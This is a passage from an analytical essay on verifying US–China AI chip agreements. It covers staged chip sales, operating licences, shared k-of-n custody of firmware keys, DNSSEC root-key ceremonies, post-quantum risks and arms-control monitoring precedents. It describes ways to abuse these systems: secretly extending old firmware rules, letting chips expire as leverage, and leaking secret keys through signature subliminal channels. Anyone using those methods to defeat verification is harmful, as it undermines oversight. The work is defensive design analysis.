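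Nobody outside China knows *v* precisely. CNAS got its production figure by averaging two forecasts. One was that Huawei would make 300,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, and the other was that it would make 600,000, plus 100,000 of a faster model. CNAS warns that output could be much higher if China solves its shortage of high-speed memory. Leverage is likely to decline as output rises, so the timing of the offer matters.

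Prices suggest that *v* was still high in late 2026, at least for companies. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China by the end of October, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to one of AsiaOne's unnamed sources. ByteDance might gladly accept an inspector in exchange for 100,000 chips, but a treaty would have to be signed by the Chinese government, which issues ByteDance's import licence and would rather it bought from Huawei. Beijing can count a shortage of foreign chips as a benefit, because it guarantees customers for domestic factories.

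AsiaOne, citing The Information, reports that Chinese officials told companies in the summer that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prefer Chinese processors for running them. This is fairly good news for verification, because American chips are hardest to replace in training, the use that a cap on training runs would have to cover. An offer to sell chips for training clusters in exchange for checks on them would therefore apply where China has most to gain from accepting.

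The United States can also undercut its own offer through the chips it allows to be sold without inspections, so it has to consider those sales too. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of a less powerful Nvidia card that complies with the export limits, for over $35 billion. Each card is a poorer substitute for an H200, but buyers don't have to open their data centres to inspection to get it.

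Newer chips would raise *v* again. But if the defence bill passes with the sales limits in its December 8 text, a president would have to go back to Congress before offering Nvidia's best chips in exchange for inspections. Congress could make an exception for sales under an agreement it had approved.

### Chips that nobody can take back

The strongest objection to all these bargains is that the United States cannot take back chips it has delivered, while China can quickly end inspections. If China expelled the inspectors after the fourth tranche, it would keep 200,000 accelerators, and the United States could do nothing about them short of sabotage or war.

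Selling the chips in tranches doesn't refute this, but it makes the loss possible to estimate. At the production rate that CNAS estimates, 40,000 H200s are worth about five weeks of China's own output, and 200,000 are worth about six months. A cautious government could accept the smaller loss to learn whether joint inspections work, but the larger one is much harder to defend.

From the third tranche onwards, the deliveries could fill a serious training cluster by themselves, so the gateway check belongs at that point. The parties could also spread the chips among several buyers and limit how many any one site may hold.

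Growth in American computing power can partly substitute for recalling exported chips. CNAS notes that this computing power has roughly tripled each year. If that continued, a fixed stock of exported chips would shrink, relative to American computing power, to a third of its initial size in one year and a ninth in two. This protects the American lead but does less for safety, because a dangerous model remains dangerous even when someone else has a bigger one.

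An operating licence comes closer to taking the chips back. Each chip would need a new signed permission every 90 days or so and would slow down or stop without it. If the chips have a useful life of four years, a buyer that abandoned the deal just after delivery would have full use of 200,000 chips for at most 90 days instead of 1,460, which cuts the seller's exposure by about 94%. A milder version, similar to Burga's proposal, would slow only the links between chips. A hospital could keep using an unlicensed server, but nobody could join thousands of these servers together for a large training run.

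The calculation assumes that the lock holds, but Chinese state laboratories would have years and plenty of spare chips to try to break it. If they succeeded once, they might be able to unlock the rest. The seller should therefore treat the 94% as a best case and choose tranche sizes it could accept even if the licences failed completely.

The licence would also be the same function that China's regulator accused Nvidia of hiding. If Washington alone controlled the licence, that would reassure the US but make China completely dependent on it for renewals. Beijing would be unlikely to accept this, since Washington could refuse to renew during a dispute over Taiwan. The design is therefore only worth offering if the two sides can agree on who signs the licence.

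Renting would greatly reduce the problem, because the chips never leave the host's building and the host can cut off the customer the same day. A neutral country could hold both American and Chinese chips for customers from either side, with gateways that both governments had inspected. Chinese companies would have to trust the host with valuable models, and they would probably keep their most sensitive work at home. Under the November rule, a foreign data centre that offered them more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing would also need an American licence. The rule therefore restricts the only form of sale that Washington could reliably reverse. A few months earlier, Washington had licensed the shipment of hundreds of thousands of chips, which it has no reliable way to take back.

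## Moving control of the keys from one state to several

An operating licence makes a staged chip sale safer for the seller, but the buyer will want to know who can refuse to renew it. The licence key is only one of several keys in a verification system. A government or company could share that key without losing real control, because it could use another key to overrule the first.

### What each key allows

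| Key or record | What its holder could do alone |
|---|---|
| Root key that certifies device identities | Certify a fake chip, or revoke a real one |
| Copies of the chips' own private keys, if the factory kept any | Impersonate real chips |
| Firmware signing key | Make real chips misreport their work or ignore other keys |
| Key that signs reference values | Make verifiers accept altered firmware |
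| Landmark server keys | Report false response times |
| Operating licence key | Keep chips running, or stop them by not renewing |
| Key that signs the chip register | Leave chips out, or list false ones |

The firmware key is the most powerful, because firmware determines which other keys the chip accepts. If Nvidia gave its licence key to a joint American and Chinese body but kept the firmware key, it could still sign an update that let the chips run without a licence.

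*Automotive HSMs* (2026) describes a similar hierarchy in cars, in which the manufacturer holds a root key that authorises intermediate keys, and these sign the firmware. A thief with a signing key could install malicious software with valid signatures across a whole fleet. If an AI chip worked this way, its vendor could appear to share control by giving a joint body an intermediate key, but could later use the root key to authorise a different one.

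Sharing control of the firmware key isn't enough either. If Nvidia still certified chips' identities, the US government could compel it to certify a key that belonged to no chip. An ordinary computer with that key could appear to be an idle accelerator in Texas while a real accelerator trained a model elsewhere. If the Commerce Department alone kept the register of chips, it could also leave some out.

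States don't have to hold every key jointly, though. A manufacturer would normally supply the table that matches each device with its public key. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that every party monitoring the factory could publish its own table instead, and outsiders could compare them. Each side could also run its own landmark servers and compile the published firmware to get its own reference values. Keeping separate records works for information about chips, because a false entry would show up as a disagreement. Firmware and licences control what a chip does, so they need joint signatures.

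### Five ways to hold a signing key

Any arrangement for holding a signing key has to prevent two things. Too few holders might be able to authorise a harmful update, or too few might be able to block a necessary one. In a *k*-of-*n* scheme, *k* holders acting together can authorise anything. If *b* holders refuse to sign, *n − b* remain, and they fall short when *n − b* is less than *k*. The smallest group that can block is therefore

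*b* = *n* − *k* + 1.

This formula covers all the main options, including the ones that people don't usually think of as voting.

| Arrangement | *k* of *n* | Holders needed to authorise an update | Holders needed to block one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor custody | 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Escrow, with a copy of the key held by a third party | 1 of 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Dual signatures | 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Seven of ten votes | 7 of 10 | 7 | 4 |
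| Three unanimous approvers | 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to *n* + 1, so for a given number of holders, making misuse harder makes obstruction easier.

Vendor custody allows the fastest security fixes because one company can write, test and sign them. Escrow adds protection against the vendor going bankrupt, or its government forbidding it to sign updates for Chinese customers. But the vendor can still sign alone, and a thief can now steal the key from either of two places. Escrow therefore helps keep updates available but gives no protection to a rival worried about misuse.

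Dual signatures are the simplest arrangement that gives Washington and Beijing equal power. Neither could change the firmware without the other's signature, but either could also delay an urgent security patch during an unrelated dispute. Even a well-meaning government would need time to study the patch, because it would be a good place to hide a new function.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* sets out a program in which the chip's guarantee processor counts the signatures of multiple key holders. The processor calculates a hash of the new firmware, ignores signatures from anyone not on its list, counts each signer only once, and accepts the update when it has *k* valid signatures. A state with four votes would therefore need four separate keys.

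The holders could instead lock a single key in a security module that works only when enough of them are present. This is easier to add to existing chips, which would only have to check one ordinary signature. But a chip would also accept a signature made without enough holders present or with a copied key, so the holders would have to trust whoever looked after the module.

### Ten votes and seven signatures

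Suppose a joint body has ten votes (*n*) and needs seven (*k*) to approve an update. A state needs four votes to block an update, because if it held only three, the other seven would be enough to approve it. Aarne and Petrie write that a major state would need at least *n − k* votes to block new rules, which would be three here, but the correct number is *n − k* + 1.

The difference could matter a great deal in a negotiation. If the United States had four votes, China three and all other countries three, the United States and the others could outvote China with exactly seven votes, even though Beijing might think it had a veto.

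Aarne and Petrie worry that a majority could use such power to slow down a type of chip that mainly one state uses, or to force a leading AI developer to share its technology. The outvoted state could also lose its votes. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* allows an update to change who may sign later updates and how many signatures those updates need. Seven votes could therefore remove the other three, unless changing the list of signers required more than seven.

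China and the United States could each have four of ten votes, with two for everyone else and a threshold of seven. Each would have a veto, but the two remaining votes would never affect the result, because China and the United States have eight votes together and neither can reach seven without the other. Raising the threshold to nine would give the remaining countries some influence, because the two large states would need at least one of their votes. If three states each wanted a veto, the threshold would have to be at least eight, because at seven each veto takes four votes, and three would take twelve.

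Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, so they concentrate on a small group of approvers who must all agree. An approver is a state or bloc whose signature the chips require before accepting new rules. Smaller states could form a bloc and act as a single approver. Requiring unanimity lets the approver least worried about AI decide how strict the rules can be, and adding approvers slows every decision.

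Letting a supermajority overrule a single state could prevent one country from becoming too powerful. Countries might accept it if they couldn't predict which of them the others would overrule. That condition seems unlikely to hold for the United States and China, which can both guess that they would be likely targets.

The threshold can also depend on the kind of change. A supermajority might have to approve new code, while a smaller majority could adjust a number within an agreed range. For example, six votes might be enough to move a cap on training runs within a range of 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ operations set in the code. This would speed up routine decisions without making six votes enough to install a hidden function.

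### A rule update with three approvers

Petrie and colleagues leave open who should set the rules on a flexHEG device, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. For an international agreement, Aarne and Petrie propose the following arrangement:

1. During assembly, the manufacturer puts the approvers' public keys into each guarantee processor.
2. To change the rules, all the approvers sign new firmware. The firmware specifies how long it will remain valid, perhaps three months.
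3. The chip's owner installs it, and an onboard clock keeps track of its age.
4. If the approvers can't agree on a replacement in time, a majority can sign an extension of the current version.
5. If the chip receives neither an update nor an extension, it locks or reverts to a restricted set of fallback rules.

The first versions might expire after only a month so that repairs spread quickly, and later ones could last longer as the firmware becomes more reliable. An isolated data centre could still take part, because someone can deliver the signed files by hand or over a one-way link. However, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that if a chip measures time by counting its own operating cycles, its owner could leave it switched off and save the remaining time for later.

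Suppose the approvers are the United States, China and a bloc of other states, and version 1 of the firmware expires on March 31.

**Agreement.** In February, all three decide to lower the cap on training runs and sign version 2. Owners have until March 31 to install it. Some could delay so they can finish a large training run under the old cap. The approvers would have to allow for a few weeks of uneven compliance, or require owners to report early which version their chips are running.

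**Deadlock.** China refuses to lower the cap. The United States and the bloc can't impose version 2, but their two signatures extend version 1 until June 30, so every chip keeps working under the old rules. Deadlock therefore favours whoever prefers the current cap and gives them little reason to compromise.

**Hostage-taking.** If extensions also needed all three signatures, China could threaten to let every governed chip stop on March 31 unless the others made concessions. Carrying out the threat would normally hurt China too, because its own chips would stop. But Aarne and Petrie warn that an approver might have found a way to bypass the lock on its own chips, and it could then disable everyone else's. If extensions needed only a majority, one approver couldn't do this alone, though two could still do it together.

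All three sign version 2. The United States and the bloc then secretly sign an extension of version 1 as well and use it in a hidden data centre. The extension is valid, and the chips there cannot detect that version 2 exists.

The number of signatures needed for an extension determines how many approvers can abuse the system in each way.

| Signatures needed to extend | Approvers who could secretly keep the old rules | Approvers who could let every chip expire |
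|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any one | All three |
| 2 | Any two | Any two |
| 3 | Only all three | Any one |

Whether requiring two signatures is a reasonable compromise depends heavily on which countries make up the bloc in the third seat. If American allies dominate it, they and the United States can extend the old rules or let them expire whenever they like, while China can only veto new ones. China would probably care more about the bloc's membership than about the number of signatures required.

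Aarne and Petrie suggest two other remedies for secret signatures. Chips could report which version they are running and block any return to an older one. This works for chips that inspectors can query, but a state could claim that any missing chips were lost in transit. Alternatively, each approver could keep its private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and cannot sign two conflicting files. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research. One difficulty is that a sensible government would want a backup of such an important key, and every backup would need a record of what the others had signed.

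If the regime only requires chips to report what they do, forced expiry isn't necessary. Owners can install updates when they choose, because each report includes which rules the chip was following. Nobody can then disable the world's chips by refusing to sign updates. The drawback is that a state can break the agreement as soon as it decides to, and the others learn about it only afterwards. For a first agreement between the United States and China, that seems acceptable, since neither is likely to give the other a way to switch off its data centres.

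Another option is a ratchet, which lets rules become looser but never stricter. It would protect buyers from abusive new restrictions. But it would also prevent the approvers from tightening the rules if AI turned out to be more dangerous than they expected, so they would have to begin with very strict rules.

### The key at the root of the internet

No rival states have run a scheme like this for chips, but since 2010 engineers from many countries have shared control of a key that helps secure the Domain Name System (DNS). The DNS translates website names into network addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that computers can detect false answers, and these signatures lead back to a single root key. The non-profit ICANN coordinates the system, and its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) looks after the root key as part of a set of functions known as IANA.

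The private root key stays inside security modules at two facilities, one in Virginia and one in California. To use it, staff hold a formal ceremony. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets two quorums:

- Three of seven "crypto officers" must take part to activate a module.
- Five of seven other people, who hold shares of a recovery key, must cooperate to restore the root key from encrypted backups if the modules fail.

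By the blocking formula, at least five officers would have to refuse to take part before a ceremony was prevented, but losing only three shares would prevent a recovery. None of these people may be affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. Verisign is the American company that maintains the root zone, the list at the top of the DNS.

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 crypto officers, seven for each facility, and seven recovery share holders. These 21 people come from 17 countries, and only three are American. Jiankang Yao, a Chinese engineer, has held a recovery share since 2010, and Dmitry Burkov, a Russian, was a crypto officer from 2010 to 2023.

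Control of the buildings matters more than this list suggests. IANA requires each facility to store everything needed to activate its modules. The officers have keys to the safe deposit boxes that hold the smart cards, and every card's PIN is the published number 11223344. Someone who controlled the building could presumably force open enough boxes and activate the key without the officers. The five share holders from outside the United States could meet the recovery quorum by themselves, but they would have nothing to decrypt because the backups are in the American facilities.

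Under the policy, "undetected" theft or misuse is completely unacceptable, and the ceremonies may be best at detection. Outside witnesses would notice if a box had been forced open. That is valuable when everyone wants the system to work, but a rival government would also want to know what it could do after detecting a breach.

The root key's signatures expire, much like flexHEG firmware. Each is valid for at most 21 days, and staff normally can't prepare any that expire more than 180 days ahead, so the supply would run out within about six months if ceremonies stopped. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, IANA revised the policy to cover cases where staff need to sign further ahead. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) also covers missing officers, closed facilities and a compromised key. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency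 KSK Rollover Plan* (2025), the operator aims to restore essential operations within 48 hours. Chip approvers would need similar plans, although a stock of extensions signed in advance would be a target for theft.

### What Washington gave up in 2016

ICANN originally managed the root key on behalf of the US Department of Commerce, as DNSSEC Deployment's *Root zone KSK practice statement issued* (2010) records. The government's power came from its contract. BTW Media's *The IANA stewardship transition and the vanishing counterparty* explains that an agency within the department could inspect performance, change future requirements, decline to renew the contract or choose another operator.

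The agency announced in March 2014 that it would give up this role, and it did so in October 2016. People from other countries had been helping to control the key for six years by then, so the government had already seen the arrangement work. ICANN now has a contract with PTI. A committee of customers monitors PTI's work, and periodic reviews can lead to a new operator.

The *IANA stewardship transition proposal* from ICG, the group that coordinated the handover, kept ICANN under American jurisdiction. ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016) requires PTI, the operator, to be an American-owned Californian non-profit with its primary operations and at least two sites in the United States. An American court could therefore still give PTI orders. A facility in Singapore or Switzerland would reduce that risk, but the contract as signed rules it out.

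The handover also left some confusion about who makes the rules. ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review Final Report* (2025) found no problems with PTI's performance, but the reviewers couldn't identify an authoritative source for DNSSEC policy. Parties that broadly agree on good practice can tolerate that gap, but two rivals would need to settle who sets policy before their first disagreement.

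The root key shows that people from many countries, including China, can run a quorum reliably for 16 years, and that a government can give up formal oversight without disrupting the service. It is much weaker evidence that rival governments could share the keys to AI chips. The holders are technical experts acting as individuals, and almost every country benefits when DNS works. Misuse would be fairly easy to spot because the root records are public, whereas a false report from a chip in a guarded data centre might never be discovered. The root key also doesn't let anyone inspect or switch off a Chinese computer. If Beijing had thought otherwise, it might have objected much more strongly to keeping the key in California and Virginia.

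### Replacing keys on chips already in use

IANA has replaced the root key twice, in 2018 and in October 2026. The second replacement is a useful guide to how long a careful change takes when the keys are in millions of devices that nobody controls centrally. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives the timetable:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | Staff generate the new key |
| January 11, 2025 | IANA publishes it alongside the old one |
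| February 10, 2025 | Devices that update automatically begin to trust it |
| October 11, 2026 | The new key starts signing |
| January 11, 2027 | IANA revokes the old key |
| March 22, 2027 | IANA removes the old key |

If a device updates automatically, it accepts the new key after the key has appeared under the old key's signature for 30 days. Chips would have to work in a similar way, so a vendor would have to sign the update that ended its own control.

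The changeover went as planned, although ICANN was looking into reports that it had affected some systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). Branscombe (2026), in *Key change*, had expected trouble mainly where AI-written software had configured its own DNS, but Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* mentions more ordinary failures, in older servers that stopped delivering email and a home router whose firmware contained only the old key. The new key had been available for 21 months. An accelerator that missed a similar change might stop working, or remain under the vendor's control without anyone noticing.

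Where the manufacturer put each key determines how much can change on a chip. *RTFM* (2024), which covers small connected devices, notes that some let a public key be securely replaced or revoked. If the manufacturer forgets to remove a debugging connection, an attacker may also be able to add keys.

| Part of the system | Can it change after sale? | What a joint body could do |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's private identity key | No, if it is in fuses | Have several parties certify the matching public key |
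| Public key that checks the first firmware | Only if the chip has a spare slot or a way to revoke the old key | Add joint keys, then revoke the vendor's |
| Public keys for later firmware and licences | Yes, by signed update | Replace them, although the holder of the first firmware key could reverse this |
| Landmark servers, reference values and register | Yes, because they are outside the chip | Replace or duplicate them at any time |

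New certificates for old identity keys would help less than they seem to. Nvidia says it destroys its copies of the private keys, but a rival can't verify that it did so years ago. For new chips, inspectors at the factory could watch each chip generate its own key.

Control of the firmware key is even harder to move. If the chip has no way to revoke the key, Nvidia could offer to destroy its private key in front of witnesses, but nobody could prove that no copy existed. IANA destroys old root keys too, but it also revokes them, so devices that follow the revocation signal stop trusting an old key even if a copy survives. A rival would need to see that the chip itself could revoke the firmware key.

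For chips with a spare slot, the transfer could go like this:

1. The approvers generate their keys in witnessed ceremonies and publish the public ones.
2. The vendor signs an update that adds these keys. For a few months, the chip accepts either the vendor's signature or the joint ones.
3. Each chip reports that it has the new keys, and inspectors compare the reports with the register.
4. The approvers jointly sign a small, harmless update and check that the chips install it.
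5. The chips permanently revoke the vendor's key, for example by blowing a fuse.

The fourth step must come before the fifth. If the approvers discovered a fault in their signing process after revoking the vendor's key, nobody could repair the chips.

Chips that lack a spare slot or missed the update would need monitoring from outside, for example by gateways on the data centre's cables. These chips would matter less as newer ones outnumbered them, but for the first few years there could be enough of them for a large secret training run.

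### When the algorithm itself is weak

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and are not publishing their methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the findings don't affect the American post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

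Shared custody does not protect against an attacker who can calculate private keys from public ones. Even if ten holders guarded their private keys perfectly, such an attacker could produce seven valid signatures without anyone's consent. A scheme that requires signatures from many countries may still rely on the same mathematics to secure all of them.

Giving each country its own national algorithm adds limited protection, because China's SM2 and many Western signature algorithms are all based on elliptic curves, so one mathematical advance could break them together. It would be safer for each approver to sign twice, once with an established algorithm and once with a post-quantum one, because an attacker would have to break both. Post-quantum signatures are larger, but this hardly matters for a file that chips receive every few months.

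*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* already recommended quantum-resistant signatures in 2025, partly because AI might speed up progress in quantum computing. The December announcement makes the advice more urgent, but chipmakers can't follow it as quickly as software companies can. An update can add a new algorithm to firmware that loads later, but the first check often happens in fixed circuits or permanent code. If that check accepts only an old algorithm, an attacker who can forge the old signature can load firmware that skips every newer check. A break in the algorithm a chip uses to prove its identity would be just as serious, since an attacker could calculate the chip's private key and impersonate the chip.

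Even the DNS root will take years to change. IANA still specifies a 2048-bit RSA key. Domain Brief reports that ICANN plans to generate a replacement in 2027 that uses the elliptic-curve algorithm ECDSA, and to retire RSA in 2029. ICANN made this plan before the December announcement. Anthropic and OpenAI didn't name the affected algorithms, so their statement doesn't settle whether the plan is still sound. But ECDSA is not one of the post-quantum standards, so another change will probably have to follow.

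A joint regime would also face a political problem. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses first and consulted it on what to disclose, which was a sensible way to protect American networks. But if the United States and China had been sharing keys at the time, only one of the two approvers would have known which signatures might be forgeable. China could not have ruled out that the United States was exploiting that knowledge.

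Two rivals are unlikely to promise to share every attack they discover, because their intelligence agencies value such secrets too highly. A more modest rule would let any approver retire an algorithm without explaining why, as long as the chips already support another that all the approvers have accepted. The approver would reveal that it had doubts about the algorithm but not how to attack it. The chips should be designed so that their last remaining algorithm can't be retired, since threatening to retire it would give an approver a new way to coerce the others.

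## Pooling monitoring data: what arms control did

With shared keys, the United States and China could both trust a signed report from a chip, but someone would still have to collect the reports and decide who may read them. Arms controllers have faced this problem several times since the 1950s. Their greatest success is a network for detecting nuclear tests, which seismologists from rival blocs built largely from national instruments. Getting from a first committee to a working international data centre took them 24 years, and the treaty behind the network is still not in force.

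### From national seismographs to a shared network

In September 1957 the United States set off a nuclear device called Rainier under the Nevada desert. It was the first underground test to contain all its radioactive products, so other countries could detect it only from the shaking of the ground. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts that the US Atomic Energy Commission first said instruments had picked up the signal no more than 400 km away. After scientists protested, the commission raised the figure to 3,700 km because of a recording from Alaska. The new figure was also doubtful, because the Alaskan instrument had recorded numerous signals of similar size within 24 hours. Nobody could settle the dispute without seeing the recordings, which is a good reason to want raw data as well as an official summary.

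Experts from East and West met in Geneva in July 1958 to design a system for monitoring a nuclear test ban. The British delegation proposed 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten sensors. The posts would have identified about 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, leaving inspectors to investigate the rest. The Soviet side expected about 20 such cases a year and the American side 100. Nobody built the system. According to *Arms Control and Verification* (Chayes, 2021), the Soviet Union later resisted an American demand for seven on-site inspections. The test ban that the two countries signed in 1963 left out underground tests.

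After another inconclusive meeting in 1973, two Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that occasional conferences would never produce anything and wanted a permanent group with a political mandate. On July 22, 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts (GSE) to study how countries could cooperate "to detect and to identify seismic events". Most seismic events are earthquakes, so a government could send an expert without committing itself to a test ban. Soviet experts missed the first session but had joined by the fourth, a year later. A Chinese expert was attending by 1986.

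The group planned to use stations that governments already had or were going to build anyway. It divided their data into two levels:

- Level I was a short daily list from each station, giving the arrival time, frequency and strength of each signal, typically ten or more a day.
- Level II was the full recording of the ground's motion, which a station would send only when someone asked about a particular event.

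Countries began by sharing Level I data, which were figures that analysts read off their seismograms by eye and sent by telex over circuits that weather services already used. These figures revealed very little about anyone's military, and the technology of the 1970s could barely have carried more data.

Three large trials followed. *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment* describes the first, in 1984, when 37 countries sent Level I reports and analysts in Washington, Moscow and Stockholm processed them. The second trial, in 1991, added full recordings and a fourth centre in Canberra. A report by the group to the Conference on Disarmament shows that participation had become wide, with Soviet, American, Chinese, Indian, Pakistani and Iranian experts all presenting national research. With several centres, neither Moscow nor Washington had to rely on the other's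 analysis.

The third trial began in January 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and used one prototype centre in Arlington, Virginia. By then the rivals were prepared to send data to a centre on American soil. Ringdal (1996), the group's scientific secretary, describes the trial as the culmination of the experts' work. More than 50 countries took part by running stations, supplying data or providing staff, and visiting scientists helped develop and evaluate the centre. The treaty organisation's centre in Vienna took over on February 20, 2000, according to North and Stead. It also received the American centre's software, in a series of releases ending in early 2002.

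Most of those 24 years passed before anyone had agreed to a treaty. The work moved to Vienna less than three and a half years after the treaty was adopted in September 1996. The experts couldn't make governments willing to agree to a test ban, but they had a tested design ready when governments became willing.

### What members receive from Vienna

The treaty bans all nuclear explosions. As of July 2026, 188 countries had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to the CTBTO (2026), which runs the monitoring while preparing for the treaty to take effect. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries with nuclear technology have ratified it. Eight of them never have: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States. A ninth, Russia, withdrew its ratification in 2023.

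The International Monitoring System operates anyway. The table uses figures from the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Facility | What it detects | Planned | Certified by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | Waves through the ground, reported continuously | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | The same, reported on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic stations | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
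| Infrasound stations | Very low-pitched sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide stations | Radioactive particles and gases | 80 | 73 |
| Laboratories | Samples from the radionuclide stations | 16 | 14 |

A national station joins the network once the CTBTO certifies that it meets the common technical specification and performance standards. The CTBTO reviews that status after any major change of equipment. The host country usually keeps running the station. The Norwegian research institute NORSAR, for example, operates six of the network's stations and serves as Norway's national data centre (*About the Treaty*). The only station certified in 2025 was in China, and technicians made maintenance visits to two other Chinese stations that year. China and the United States both host stations, although neither has ratified the treaty.

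Every signatory can obtain the raw recordings as well as Vienna's analysis, and within hours of a suspicious event it receives an estimate of the time, place, depth and size. A government that doubts the estimate can do the calculation again. In simplified form, each station supplies one equation:

arrival time = time of the event + distance from the event ÷ wave speed

Locating a seismic event means solving for its latitude, longitude, depth and time, so four well-placed stations are enough. Each further station provides a check. If one country falsified its data, the arrival time it reported would no longer fit those from its neighbours. The treaty organization in Vienna leaves governments to decide whether anyone has broken the treaty, which is probably one reason they tolerate such an open system.

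Governments have also kept their own monitoring, and the United States still doesn't rely on the shared network alone. Arms control treaties call a state's satellites, seismic stations and similar assets "national technical means", and the test-ban treaty lets members use information from them when requesting an inspection. These assets matter most for small explosions. A 1969 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) warned that tests below one kiloton would be hard to detect, especially if the tester muffled the shock. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports an American experiment with ordinary explosives to improve detection of such muffled tests, which China is alleged to conduct in secret.

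On-site inspections cannot start until the treaty enters into force, so the treaty's organization in Vienna can report a suspicious tremor but cannot send inspectors to investigate. Much of the equipment is getting old, and members have frozen the budget for 2026 and 2027 in cash terms. In August, The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported that funding problems were threatening the monitoring work.

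### A sensor on the other side's territory

A distant seismometer might miss a small nuclear test that a nearby one would catch, so American planners also wanted sensors inside the Soviet Union. But a sensor near a Soviet test site would be under Soviet guard while sending data to the Americans, and each side would expect the other to cheat. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, spent years on this problem. The host country had to be able to read everything the sensor sent, to check that it wasn't being used to spy. The monitoring country had to know that the data was genuine. Neither could be able to forge data, because a forged reading could hide a test or make it look as if one had happened.

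It helps to see why the simpler designs fail:

1. The sensor encrypts its readings with a key that only the Americans know. They can trust the data, but the Soviet hosts cannot tell what else the box is transmitting.
2. The sensor sends its readings openly and adds a tag, a short code computed from the reading and a secret key. The hosts can now read everything. But the Americans need the same secret key to check the tag, so they could invent an explosion and tag it correctly. A neutral country would not know whom to believe.
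3. The sensor signs its readings with a private key, and everyone checks them with the public one. Being able to check a reading no longer means being able to forge one. But whoever built the sensor may have kept a copy of the private key, or the hosts may say that a defector stole it.

Generating the key inside the box, after both sides have sealed it, removes much of the last problem. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* gives Simmons's full solution, which was to combine several authentication channels so that each party had to trust only the part it had contributed. For example, the box could contain three signing units, one each from the host, the monitor and a neutral country. A reading would count only if all three signatures were valid, so a forger would need the help of every party.

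The neutral unit makes it harder for the host to disown a reading it later regrets. The host could publish its own key and claim that the Americans had used it to fake the data. With only two units, the Americans could have done so, but with three they would also need the neutral unit's signature. This is an early form of the k-of-n signature, with k equal to n, applied to evidence instead of firmware.

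Simmons assumed that the sensor worked and considered only the risk that someone would tamper with its data. This was reasonable for a seismometer in a steel tube at the bottom of a concrete-filled hole, because it would record the vibrations of anyone trying to dig it out. An AI chip has no such defence. It sits in its owner's building, where the owner can unplug it or take it to a laboratory.

Today's chips are closest to the third design, with Nvidia as the builder. Washington could compel Nvidia to forge reports whether the US was monitoring chips in China or hosting them in Texas, so changing who monitors whom doesn't help Beijing. Beijing would need its own signing unit next to the chip, perhaps in the gateway on the data centre's cables.

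The proposed security processor, flexHEG, may also conflict with Simmons's first condition. In Petrie and colleagues' design, the processors encrypt the counts they send one another, so the chip's owner couldn't read them, much as the Soviet hosts couldn't read the messages in the first design. A rival might accept this if it had examined the processor thoroughly, but it wouldn't have to trust the processor as much if the messages were signed and left unencrypted.

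### Messages hidden in signatures

A message that both sides can read can still carry hidden information. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a plan the United States was considering in 1978 to let the Soviet Union count U.S. Minuteman missiles without learning where they were. Trucks would shuffle about 100 missiles among 1,000 silos. A sensor in each silo would report whether the silo held a missile, and sign the report so that the Soviet Union could verify it and the United States could not forge it. The reports were not supposed to identify the silos, because the Soviet Union could then have targeted the missiles.

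Simmons discovered that the signatures could reveal which silo a sensor was in. Many signature methods use a fresh random number each time, so the same message has a huge number of valid signatures. A rigged sensor could keep trying random numbers until ten chosen bits of the signature matched the silo's number. Ten bits can represent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 values, enough for every silo, and finding a suitable signature would take about 1,000 attempts on average. The result would look like any other valid signature. The two countries never used the plan.

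The same trick would work on AI chips. If a chip leaked ten bits in each daily integrity check, it could reveal a customer's 256-bit encryption key in 26 days, and that key might be enough to read the customer's other traffic. Chips couldn't leak a large model this way, because even 20,000 of them would release only about 25 kilobytes a day in total.

One remedy is to use a method that allows only one valid signature for each message, as some forms of RSA do. But a quantum computer could break RSA, and the American post-quantum standards let the signer choose among several valid signatures. A gateway can't overwrite the random part of a signature without making it invalid. It is probably better to check the chip's signature inside the data centre and release only the result, under a signature whose random number both sides helped to choose. The common specification would have to provide for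 this.

### Satellites, flights, plutonium and reactors

Other attempts at sharing had different starting points and mostly went less well. The table sets them beside the seismic network.

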